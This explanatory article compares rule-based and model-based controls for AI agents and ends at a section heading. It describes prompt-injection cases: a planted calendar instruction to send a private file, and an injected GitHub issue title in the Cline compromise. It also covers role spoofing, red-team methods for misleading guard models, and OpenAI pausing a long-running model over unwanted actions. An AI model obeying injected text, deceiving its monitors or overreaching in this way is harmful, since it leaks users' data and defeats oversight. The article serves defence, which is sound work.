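# Combining a language model's reasoning with program analysis to keep AI agents safe

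## How agents come to act wrongly, and two kinds of control

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, which are programs outside the model that search a mailbox, run code or move money. Because the agent picks its own next step, a misreading can lead it to send an email or delete a file by mistake. Engineers restrain agents in two broad ways. A fixed control is a check carried out by ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same input. Many fixed controls rest on program analysis, which uses a program's code or a record of its run to work out what the program can do or what its values depend on. A model-based control relies on a language model's judgement of what an action means. The two kinds of control miss different problems, which is the main reason to combine them. What each one misses is easiest to understand by looking at how agents go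 wrong.

### The agent loop

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent receives a system prompt written by its developer and a request from its user. It may fetch background documents from a database, and it may reason in writing about what to do. Then it generates a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments, such as a recipient and a message body. Software around the model executes the call and adds the result to the context, the text that the model reads before each step. The model uses this longer context to generate the next call, and the loop repeats until the task is finished.

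Suppose a user asks an assistant to email a reminder to everyone attending Thursday's meeting. The assistant can read the calendar, search the user's files and send email with attachments. It calls the calendar tool, which returns an entry with a title, a time, a list of attendees and a free-text description. An outsider wrote the description and added it to the calendar by sending an invitation. The description includes an instruction to send a private file to a stranger's address.

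The outcome depends on the model, which may write the reminder and ignore the sentence, or treat the sentence as another request and send the file. If it sends the file, no part of the loop has malfunctioned. The software executed a well-formed call to a valid address, with permissions the user had granted.

This is prompt injection, in which text the agent reads makes it act on an outsider's instructions. Wang and colleagues class prompts as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and background databases as somewhere in between, but all of these inputs end up in the same context.

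### An outsider's text, or the agent's own doing

A case from February 2026 shows how much a single line of text can cause. Cline is a coding assistant that developers install from npm, a public registry of software packages. On 17 February, someone used a compromised publishing token to release an unauthorised version. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the only change was a script that installed OpenClaw alongside Cline. OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source AI agent with full access to the machine it runs on. The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, by the count in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

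Cline used an AI agent to sort incoming problem reports on GitHub. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the intruder's first access to a report whose title contained a prompt injection. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* explains that any GitHub user could trigger the agent by opening a report, and that the agent had broad permission to run commands and edit files. SafeDep also cautions that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the token was stolen, so the injection is the most likely explanation but is unproven.

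Agents also do harm without an outsider's involvement. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had earlier paused internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks, after limited use inside the company revealed failures that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI attributes the failures to persistence, because a model that keeps working at a hard problem has more opportunities to take an unwanted action. The company restored limited access after building new evaluations, adding monitoring of whole runs and giving users more control.

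The two causes are harder to separate than these incidents suggest. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model is told to summarise emails and never to obey requests inside them. A friendly email about a team event asks the reader to confirm receipt, and the model sends the confirmation. Nobody attacked the model, but it made the same mistake that attackers exploit. A filter that looks for malicious content would find none in that email, whereas a rule against sending mail during a summary would have stopped the action whatever its cause.

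### Why the model mixes up instructions and data

Zverev and colleagues also turn the confusion into something measurable. Write g(s, d) for a model's output when it gets the instruction s and the data d. Take a short extra task x, the probe, and put it first among the instructions and then in the data. The separation score is the expected difference D between the two outputs:

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

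A model that just joins its two inputs together scores zero, because it makes no difference which input contains the probe. The researchers chose probes that leave a recognizable word in the answer if the model carries them out. In one case, the task is to judge the mood of a paragraph about a product launch, and an unrelated sentence in the paragraph asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the answer, the model has carried out the probe instead of treating it as part of the text. On a dataset of 9,160 such cases, no model they tested separated instructions from data well. Careful prompting and further training either helped little or made the models less useful.

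Those models date from 2024, but the problem persists. Chat software labels each part of the context with a role, such as user or tool, and developers train models to give user text more authority than tool text. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers on models' internal activity to measure which role a model assigns to a passage. They found that style influenced the assigned role more than the label did, so models assigned the user role to text that sounded like a user even when it was inside a tool result. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

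Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, tested newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 among them. They compared how often a model follows a command that the user gives with how often it follows the same command when a tool result passes it off as the user's. Across six models the second rate was between 63% and 104% of the first. (They let the attacker insert any text at all into the tool result, which is more than many real tools allow, so a deployed system may do better.)

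Databases once had a very similar problem, called SQL injection after the language of the queries. A carelessly written website builds a query by pasting a visitor's text into a command, and the database executes any command language in that text. Engineers solved this with the parameterised query. The program first sends the query with a blank in it, the database works out the query's structure, and only then does the visitor's text go into the blank, as a value. Because the database has already parsed the query, nothing in the text can become a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) attributes the cure to this fixed structure rather than to better recognition of malicious queries.

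The same fix doesn't work for agents, because a database has a parser and a grammar that tell code from values, and a language model has neither. It has to read the calendar entry to write the reminder, and it reads the entry the same way it reads the request. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous for this reason, since it suggests that a full cure is coming. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with privileges that an outsider may always be able to trick it into using.

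"Inherently" may be too strong. Edelman and colleagues point out that special markers in the context, which message text can never contain, show the true role of each message, and that even a very small network could learn to use them. Current models have learned to use other cues, because those work just as well in ordinary training data. If so, better training might eventually fix the failure. David C advises constraining what the system can do with safeguards that are not themselves language models. That advice holds even if training could fix the failure, because someone who has to deploy an agent now can't wait for it.

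### Fixed controls

The oldest of these safeguards is the reference monitor, a trusted program that checks every tool call and allows or refuses it. Narisetty and colleagues take the idea from a 1972 study by the security researcher James Anderson, who set three requirements: nothing may bypass the monitor, nobody may tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. The monitor applies a policy, a set of written rules for which tool calls it may allow, with which arguments and when.

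A good policy follows the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its job requires. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, tried a simple version in which the model chooses the tools for a task before it reads any untrusted text and can't use any others afterward. Attacks then succeeded in only 7.5% of cases. But this method doesn't block attacks that need only the tools the task itself requires, which was true of 17% of their cases. The meeting reminder is an example, because it needs the email tool, which can also attach a file.

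Labels get further. A label is a mark on a piece of data that says how far to trust it (integrity) or who may see it (confidentiality). When the agent combines two pieces of data x and y into a new piece z, the labels combine too, always in the cautious direction:

integrity(z) = the lower of integrity(x) and integrity(y)

readers(z) = only those who may read both x and y

The rule for integrity goes back to Kenneth Biba's work in the 1970s. Systems that carry labels along in this way and refuse actions that break a rule about them use information-flow control. In the example, the user is the only permitted reader of the private file, and therefore of any message that contains it. The stranger is not a permitted reader, so the monitor refuses the call, however persuasive the planted sentence was and even if the assistant had its own mistaken reason for sending the file.

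The attendees' addresses for the reminder come from the same calendar entry as the planted sentence, and an outsider may have supplied both. A strict rule that untrusted data must never choose a recipient blocks both the attack and the user's own request. A looser rule that trusts the attendee list works only if the list is trustworthy. Someone also has to assign the first labels, and Narisetty and colleagues note that these are wrong if the user pastes a stranger's text into the request.

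A fixed control also can't assess meaning. It uses only the tool's name, the arguments and perhaps the labels, so it can't distinguish a sensible reminder from a misleading one if both go to the right people. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. Even if the tools and the recipient are fixed beforehand, text injected into the calendar can change the body of the message. Some harms involve no tool call, such as an answer that praises a hotel because the hotel's listing contained an instruction to do so.

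### Model-based controls

Language models are good at interpreting meaning. Safety training teaches the agent's own model to refuse harmful requests and to rank its developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a tool result. A guard model is a language model, often a separate one, that assesses or filters an agent's inputs or actions. Either model may recognize that a private file is irrelevant to a reminder, even though no rule mentions the file or the stranger. Either may also recognize that attaching the agenda is fine when the user has asked for it, which a blanket ban on attachments would forbid. Because these models assess the action and not only its source, they can catch some of an agent's own overreach.

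A guard model works by reading, so text that an outsider wrote can mislead it as well as the agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues grant that a guard makes attacks harder, since the attacker now has to deceive two models, but they do not see it as a guarantee. A guard also cannot tell where a piece of text came from unless the surrounding software records the source and passes it on.

Its protection is also probabilistic. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for attacks on coding agents using Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025: 4.7% succeeded within one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred. A guard can also be too strict. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a small trained classifier that stopped the agent whenever a tool result looked like an injection, and it stopped so many harmless runs that the agent became much less useful.

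### How to tell whether a control works

Those two kinds of error need separate measures. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that reach the attacker's goal. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that a defence blocks. Utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, also matters because a defence could achieve an attack success rate of zero by refusing every tool call. Utility is related to the false alarm rate but differs from it, because an agent may fail a task through its own errors or work around a wrongly blocked call and still finish.

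Most of the evidence on agent defences comes from AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues built. It simulates four workplaces, with working tools and invented data. Each workplace has user tasks, such as paying a bill or summarising appointments, and injection tasks, which are an attacker's goals. Every pairing of a user task with an injection task from the same workplace is one security case.

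| Workplace | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The environment places the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. After the run, ordinary code checks the result, such as whether money was moved or a message was sent. An attack counts as successful only if it achieves the attacker's specific goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the judge. They report utility both without an attack and under attack. Under attack, a task counts as completed only if the agent also avoids harmful side effects. They do not measure the false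 alarm rate, so a reader has to infer it from how much a defence lowers utility.

AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes every part of it, which makes defences look slightly better than they are. One travel attack tells the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details. It never succeeded, although the agent often did one of the two. Weak agents can similarly look safe because they follow the injected instruction but fail to carry it out. The attack success rate also leaves out overreach, since every security case involves an attacker. Finally, AgentDojo's attacks are written in advance, whereas a real attacker may know the defence and design an attack to get around it.

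Researchers still use AgentDojo widely. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran it on 13 models, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it now has over 900 pairings. Old and new results are hard to compare because the benchmark has grown. In UK AISI's *AgentDojo*, a version that the British government's AI Security Institute maintains, Workspace has 14 injection tasks, up from six, so it now supplies well over half of all cases, up from 38%. In the original version, an attack on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, succeeded 47.7% of the time with no defence in place. In the institute's version, an attack of the same name on the same model succeeded 31.4% of the time, also with no defence.

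## When two unlike controls do better than one

An attack success rate is an average over the attacks in a test, so two controls with the same rate may let through different attacks. Suppose the text planted in the calendar entry tells the meeting assistant to add a line to the reminder asking everyone for their passwords. The label rule that protects the private file permits this, because the assistant is sending ordinary text to the right people. A guard model would probably catch it, since asking for passwords has nothing to do with reminding people about a meeting. But the guard might approve sending the private file if the planted text gave a plausible reason.

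An attack is structural if code can detect it by checking something such as the tool, the recipient or the source of the data. It is semantic if the rules permit every part of the call and the harm lies in what the text means. Good rules stop structural attacks, and a model has some chance of stopping semantic ones, so using both can stop more attacks than using either alone. How many more depends on how engineers combine the two and on which attacks each one misses.

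### Two ways to join them

One way to combine rules with a guard model is to execute a call only if both approve it. If an attacker misleads the guard, the damage is limited because the guard's approval never overrides a refusal by the rules. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* makes this a general requirement: a risk signal, such as a score for unusual behaviour, may tighten the limits on an agent but must never grant it more access. The drawback is that when the rules block a harmless call by mistake, the guard can't override them.

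The other way is to have the model supply facts or rules, which a fixed check then enforces. A model might read the user's request and write a rule that, for this task, the agent may email only the attendees, with no attachments. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes its commercial version in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*. Staff can write a policy in ordinary language, which software translates into Cedar, a formal language for access rules. They can then review the result before it takes effect.

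This second arrangement can loosen limits as well as tighten them, so it can reduce false alarms, but the check enforces whatever the model gave it. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes permissions that change with the task, so that an agent helping with creative writing, for instance, can't delete files. In *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison doubts that this can work well. The only method he can think of is to add more AI to adjust the permissions, and injected text could influence that AI too. His objection is strongest when the model sets permissions after reading untrusted text. If the model works only from the user's request, before the agent opens the calendar, the person who planted the text can't influence it.

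The two arrangements also fail differently. When a model supplies the rules, a single mistake by the model can be enough:

P(system fails) = P(model wrong) + P(model right) × P(check fails, given that the model was right)

Here "wrong" means the model supplied something that lets the attack through. A simple check rarely fails, so nearly all the risk comes from the first term. When both controls must approve, an attack has to get past both, and the probabilities multiply.

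### How often both controls miss

For two controls A and B that must both approve an action, the chance that an attack gets through is:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A failed)

The second factor is easy to get wrong because it is B's failure rate on only the attacks that A misses, which may be very different from B's failure rate on all attacks. The two rates are equal only if the failures are independent, meaning that B is equally likely to miss an attack whether or not A misses it.

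An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 60% of attacks are structural and 40% are semantic. The rules stop every structural attack and no semantic one, so they miss 40% overall. An engineer wants to add a guard model and has two candidates, X and Y, each of which misses half of all attacks:

| Share of attacks missed | Structural | Semantic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
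| Rules alone | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| Model X alone | 70% | 20% | 50% |
| Model Y alone | 36.7% | 70% | 50% |
| Rules and X | 0% | 20% | 8% |
| Rules and Y | 0% | 70% | 28% |

X misses 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 50% of attacks overall, and Y misses 0.6 × 0.367 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 50%. Only semantic attacks get past the rules. X misses 20% of these, so the rules and X together miss 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of all attacks. Y misses 70% of them, so the rules and Y together miss 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%. If the failures were independent, either pair would miss 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. X is the better addition to the rules because it catches most of the semantic attacks they miss, even though it is much worse than Y at catching structural attacks.

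The overall miss rates, 40% and 50%, show only that the pair misses between 0% and 40% of attacks. To narrow that range, an engineer has to run the second control on the attacks that the first one let through. In Anthropic's browser tests from November 2025, for example, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no added safeguards, 7.6% with an older set and 1.4% with an improved set. The older set therefore stopped only about one in twenty of the attacks that had beaten the model.

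The overall rates also assume that attackers keep to the 60/40 mix, which they have no reason to do. An attacker who learns that the rules stop every structural attack will use only semantic ones. Each attempt then succeeds 20% of the time against the rules combined with X, and 70% against the rules combined with Y.

Against X alone, an attacker would choose structural attacks and succeed 70% of the time. Adding the rules cuts the attacker's best rate to 20%. Against Y alone, the attacker would choose semantic attacks and also succeed 70% of the time, but adding the rules doesn't change that rate. In a test with a fixed mix of attacks, the rules would cut Y's misses from 50% to 28%, but this improvement disappears once the attacker adapts. The 20% rate for X with the rules is for one attempt, so an attacker who can keep trying will do better.

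### False alarms add up

When either control can refuse a call, the pair also blocks every harmless call that either one blocks. Suppose the rules block 3% of harmless calls and the guard blocks 5%. Together they block between 5%, if the guard blocks every harmless call that the rules block, and 8%, if they never block the same one. If their errors are independent, they block 1 − 0.97 × 0.95, or about 7.9%.

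Unlike controls are probably near the top of that range, because they block calls for different reasons. A rule may block an email because the address came from an outsider's invitation, while a guard may block one because the message sounds odd. This difference keeps them from missing the same attacks, but also from raising the same false alarms.

Even a low rate of false alarms per call can interrupt many tasks. If a task needs ten calls and false alarms occur independently across calls, a 5% rate interrupts about 40% of tasks, and an 8% rate about 57%. The system could ask the user to confirm doubtful calls instead of refusing them, but AWS warns that people who must approve every action start approving by reflex.

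Attacks are usually rare compared with ordinary work, so a second control may refuse many harmless calls for each attack it stops. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 calls, ten of which are attacks in the 60/40 mix. With the rules alone, four attacks succeed on average. Adding X reduces that to 0.8 but also refuses between 2,000 and 5,000 more harmless calls. Those refusals may be acceptable if a successful attack could empty a bank account, but not if it could only misfile a note. It makes sense to use a guard only on calls that could do serious harm, because there are fewer harmless calls to block and stopping each attack prevents more damage.

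### Google's case for a hybrid

Díaz and colleagues recommend using both kinds of control, in two layers. The first layer is a policy engine, which serves as the reference monitor. It checks whether an action is irreversible, whether it involves money and whether the agent has recently read untrusted data, then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user. In one of their examples, the engine blocks purchases over $500 and asks for confirmation for those between $100 and $500.

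They acknowledge that this layer has limits. An agent that reads a document and then sends an email may be sending a summary the user asked for, or it may be leaking the document. A simple fixed rule can't easily distinguish the two, and writing rules for every such case across a large set of tools is slow and hard to scale. Their second layer therefore uses models in several ways: developers train the agent's model on examples of attacks, guard models check inputs and outputs for signs of an attack, and another model may predict whether a plan will end badly. That prediction can also make the policy engine stricter, which combines the two ways of joining controls. But models "can still be fooled by novel attacks", so they conclude that "neither approach is sufficient in isolation". Google was still presenting a hybrid framework in 2026, at a cloud security event run by the SANS Institute,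 which trains security staff.

Willison likes the policy engine but has trouble seeing why a layer that can't guarantee anything is worth adding. The invented example partly answers his doubt, since Model X guarantees nothing but cuts the success rate of a semantic attack from 100% to 20%. His doubt is more persuasive where a single success would be a disaster and the attacker has unlimited attempts.

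Another criticism is that it can be unclear what standard a guard model should apply. Díaz and colleagues say that an agent's actions should match the user's intent. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Google's approach to AI Agents* asks whose interests count if a travel company builds its booking agent on Google's model, since the customer, the travel company and Google may want different things. A guard model can't tell a good booking from a bad one without an answer to that question.

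If the hybrid position is right, a pair of controls will miss far fewer attacks than the better of the two alone, including attacks designed to beat the pair, and users will tolerate the extra false alarms. The position would be much weaker if guard models mostly caught attacks that the policy engine already stops, because the second layer would then add cost and delay but very little safety.

### SANS and AWS: rules have the last word

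In September 2026, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute worked with three AWS security specialists to publish guidance for companies that already run agents. "The model is never the control," they write, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. Their reason is that an instruction in a prompt can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden". If an agent must show each user only certain records, the database should apply that user's permissions when it fetches the records. The model then never receives a record that it might be manipulated into revealing.

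The most important pattern in their guidance is default-deny, where the system refuses any tool call that no rule allows. This protection doesn't depend on the model behaving well. High-impact actions go to a person, however confident the model is. They also advise against giving any one component all three of sensitive data, contact with the outside world and exposure to untrusted content, because text planted in that content could then make the component leak the data.

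The slogan sounds more absolute than AWS's own position. AWS calls fixed controls outside the agent "the starting point" and adds small trained classifiers that look for prompt injection. It also expects that specialised agents might one day replace some of the fixed limits, if experience shows that they do better. So AWS and Google disagree less about whether to use models than about how much authority to give them. (AWS also sells a product that enforces such controls, so it has a commercial interest in the advice.)

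Default-deny doesn't stop the line asking for passwords, because the assistant sends it in a call that the rules allow. Human approval doesn't obviously help either, since few companies would treat a meeting reminder as high-impact. Incident reports are the best test of this position. It gains support if investigators keep finding hijacked agents that did no harm because a fixed check held, and if successful attacks exploit a missing rule. Harm that passes through correctly written rules would count against it, as would companies loosening their rules because staff can't get work done.

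### NVIDIA on judges that attackers mislead

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026) describes six months of work on AI agents by the company's red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The safeguard the team met most often was a system prompt telling the agent to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model judging the inputs or outputs. The team reports that attackers can reliably get past both, because both "inherit the same probabilistic, unreliable behavior as the LLM itself".

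The team succeeded with three general approaches: presenting harmful activity as legitimate, moving an agent toward it gradually over many exchanges, and concealing it in routine work. The last approach shows why a judge may add so little. A coding agent often has to install software packages, so a model judging its actions tends to approve an installation, even when an outsider has influenced the choice of package. The agent and its judge then make the same mistake for the same reason. In the formula, the judge's failure rate on attacks that have already misled the agent is close to 100%, so multiplying by it barely changes the result.

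OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of deception con artists use on people. A convincing story can mislead both an agent and its judge, but it has no effect on a rule that blocks sending private files to strangers.

NVIDIA still sees a role for model judges. Its red team lists recommended controls in rough order of importance, and the last is to use recent models, particularly as judges, because they can be harder to manipulate. NVIDIA's safety and security teams take a similar view of controls that guide an agent's behaviour and controls that limit its access: "Both are necessary; only one is authoritative." They add that if a policy is wrong, the system will enforce it perfectly consistently.

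The red team doesn't give success rates or say how many judges resisted its attacks, so its report is good evidence that skilled people can mislead model judges but weak evidence about how often they do. To decide where a judge belongs, we need to know what share of the attacks that mislead the agent the judge also approves. NVIDIA is right to put model judges last if that share stays high with the newest models as judges, but a judge deserves a higher place if the share stays low even when attackers know about it and tailor their attacks to it.

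### The case for training the model

None of these companies proposes to rely on training alone, but training has improved so much that a builder can reasonably ask how much the other layers still add. The strongest figures come from Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Schneier (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that, on a test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The rates for the previous version, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. For the best model from any other company, the rate within 15 attempts was 16.5%.

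Training also doesn't have to make an agent less useful. Google DeepMind (2025) trained its Gemini models to ignore planted instructions and reported no significant loss on normal tasks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a later experiment in which university researchers trained a small model to check before each action whether the action served the user's request. Standard attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, and the model completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%. An agent protected by a separate detector was much less useful, because the detector discarded every document it flagged, along with the information the agent needed. Under one attack, that agent finished only 16% of its users' tasks.

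A well-trained model can also deal with harms that nobody wrote a rule for, including some that involve no tool call. OpenAI hopes users will come to trust an agent like a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend", as quoted in The Decoder. OpenAI also said that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to Fortune (2025). These statements are compatible because people trust colleagues who could fall for a scam, though employers also set spending limits for colleagues they trust.

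The main weakness of the case is that a low attack success rate in one setting doesn't carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that 0.5% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 on Gray Swan's test, compared with 7.03% in a coding environment where the attacker adapted to the model. Claude Sonnet 5 is less robust than Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test but more robust in browsers, where The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives attack success rates of 0.93% for Sonnet 5 and 3.7% for Opus 5. The small model from the university experiment and two others also did worse against persistent attackers, who rewrote their text about 250 times and succeeded in up to 10% of 40 especially hard cases.

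More training data doesn't reliably help. Help Net Security reports that the same researchers trained one copy of a model on 7,132 successful attacks from one automated tool and another copy on 4,282 from a different tool. The copy with more data did worse against new attacks. At worst, attackers hijacked 19 of its 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think the larger collection mostly repeated a few tricks in new words. If so, buyers can learn little from a vendor's claim to have trained or tested an agent on thousands of attacks unless the vendor also says how many kinds of attack there were.

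The most impressive result, no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, came from a combination of controls. According to The Decoder, it holds only with two added layers, one that scans incoming data for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. Even then, zero successes in 129 scenarios is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, assuming the scenarios are a fair sample of what the agent will meet. Someone who wanted to rely mainly on training would need evidence from testers outside the company that attacks rarely succeed with those layers switched off, on tools and kinds of attack that the model never saw in training.

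## Checking code and tools before the agent uses them

Engineers can do part of the work of restraining an agent before it starts, by inspecting the tools it will call. A flaw in a tool can turn a harmless-looking call into a dangerous one. Suppose the meeting assistant has a tool that fetches an agenda by name:

```
def read_agenda(name):
    path = "/agendas/" + name
    return open(path).read()
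```

The agent fills in `name`, perhaps copying it from a calendar entry that an outsider wrote. File names can include symbols that mean "go up one folder", so the outsider can choose a name that leads out of the agendas folder and makes the tool return a private file. Engineers call this flaw path traversal.

Static analysis looks for such flaws by examining code without running it. One common kind, taint analysis, starts from two lists. Sources are the places where untrusted data enters a program, such as `name`. Sinks are the operations where that data can do harm, such as `open`. The analyser draws a graph of how values move through the program and searches for a route from a source to a sink, here from `name` to `path` to `open`. A sanitiser is a step that makes the data safe, such as a check that the finished path is still inside the agendas folder. Li, Dutta and Naik (2024), in *IRIS*,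 define a flaw as a source s and a sink t for which:

there is a path s = v₁, v₂, …, vₖ = t, and no vᵢ is a sanitiser

Information-flow control also tracks untrusted data, but only during the current run, whereas taint analysis is meant to cover every run the code allows.

### Missed flaws and false alarms

An analyser can only find routes between points on its lists. CodeQL, a widely used analyser from GitHub, has hand-written lists covering more than 360 Java library modules, but it missed a serious flaw in cron-utils, a small library that reads schedules. When someone enters an invalid schedule, cron-utils puts the text into an error message and passes the message to a function in another library, which executes certain expressions in the message as code. CodeQL missed the flaw because its lists did not include that function as a sink.

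False alarms arise because the analyser doesn't account for a project's conventions. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the analyser CodeQL on the open-source project gpac and got 6,345 warnings that the code used a pointer without checking whether it was empty. Of these, 4,827 were false alarms because gpac's conventions guarantee that the pointer is never empty.

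A language model can often infer what an unfamiliar function does from its name and documentation, but it loses track of long or tangled code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, judged one function safe because a later line released its memory, but missed an earlier exit that skips that line. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both searched a file of more than 17,000 lines for functions that allocate memory, and both missed one that the project defined itself.

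### IRIS: a model names the ends, an analyser finds the paths

IRIS, the system that Li, Dutta and Naik built, gives the model the questions about meaning and leaves the path-finding to CodeQL. It takes a Java project and one class of flaw, then works in four steps:

1. CodeQL lists the outside library functions that the project calls, along with the parameters of the project's own public functions.
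2. The model labels the sources and sinks among them for that class of flaw.
3. CodeQL uses those labels as its lists and searches the whole project for unsanitised paths.
4. The model reads the code around each path, explains whether the path is exploitable and then gives a verdict.

In cron-utils, the model labelled the source and sink that CodeQL had no labels for. CodeQL then found eight paths from source to sink, and the model discarded five as false alarms.

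The last step keeps a warning only if both the analyser and the model support it. This reverses the arrangement in which a tool call needs approval from both a rule and a guard model, where either one can block the call. Requiring agreement on warnings reduces false alarms, but it also means the model can discard a real flaw.

IRIS's developers tested it on 120 publicly recorded flaws that they collected from real Java projects and checked by hand. The projects average 300,000 lines of code. A tool got credit for finding a flaw if any path it reported ran through the code that was later repaired. CodeQL alone found 27 of the flaws, and IRIS with GPT-4 found 55.

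On average, 84.8% of the paths IRIS reported in a project still missed the known flaw, compared with 90.0% for CodeQL. This measure can overstate the error rate because it counts any other genuine flaw as a mistake. When the researchers inspected 50 random IRIS reports by hand, 27 showed a potential opening for an attacker.

They also tested GPT-4's source and sink labels separately. With GPT-4's sources and CodeQL's own sinks, the system found 36 flaws. With CodeQL's sources and GPT-4's sinks, it found 24, fewer than CodeQL alone. The final sorting step helped only when the model was capable enough, and smaller models made the results worse. *With a Little Help from My LLM Friends* (2025) describes a similar result with Semgrep, a simpler analyser that matches patterns in code. Some models lowered accuracy when they sorted Semgrep's reports, but each newer model did better.

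### Coding agents overtake the combination

Li, Dutta and Naik did not test a model working alone on whole projects, which they thought models could not yet handle. By 2026 this had changed. Li, Jiang and colleagues tested analysers, systems combining analysers with models, and two general coding agents on 265 known flaws in Java and C/C++. The agents could search files and run commands, but they had no specialised pipeline for finding flaws. The table below combines the results for the four classes of Java flaw that IRIS covers. Recall is the share of known flaws that a method found, and precision is the share of its reports that matched a known flaw.

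| Method | Flaws found (of 105) | Recall | Reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL alone | 17 | 16% | 211 | 8% |
| IRIS with GPT-4 | 43 | 41% | 801 | 5% |
| IRIS with GPT-5.4 | 33 | 31% | 443 | 7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 60 | 57% | 117 | 51% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 82 | 78% | 275 | 30% |

IRIS again found about twice as many flaws as CodeQL, but both agents found more than IRIS. GPT-5.4 found 33 flaws when run in IRIS and 60 when run in Codex, so IRIS's fixed sequence of steps probably limited the model. The researchers conclude the same about specialised systems in general.

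The agents' lead may come partly from training data, because these flaws and their repairs are public and the models may have already seen them. The researchers turned off internet search, but that doesn't rule this out. They also ran every method on 24 current projects, most in versions newer than the models' training data. In those projects, 32% of Codex's reports on Java code were false, compared with 79% for IRIS with GPT-5.4 and 82% for Claude Code. Codex labeled the reports as true or false, including its own. People rechecked 621 of its labels and agreed with about 94%, but its judgments of its own reports still deserve some suspicion.

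Program analysis may still help a strong agent if it supplies facts instead of dictating the steps. In a test on 50 memory leaks, Li, Jiang and colleagues gave each tool a complete list of the project's functions for allocating and releasing memory. With the list, CodeQL found 28 leaks instead of 3, Codex found 45 instead of 34, and Claude Code found 48 instead of 40. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (2026) compared Claude Code with and without added symbolic reasoning on three types of flaw, using 116 to 183 cases of each. Symbolic reasoning raised recall by 9 to 13 percentage points. Precision rose slightly for two types but fell from 84% to 78% for the third, in which a program uses memory it has already released.

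Giving the model more freedom can make results worse. *Less Is More* (2026) describes QLCoder, an agent that writes whole CodeQL queries and did worse when it could compile and run them without limit. The paper also notes that none of the systems it reviews were tested with different amounts of model involvement under controlled conditions. Someone choosing an approach today has good reason to start with a capable coding agent and give it facts from a program analyser, but should test the combination on their own code.

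### Flaws in tool servers and agent software

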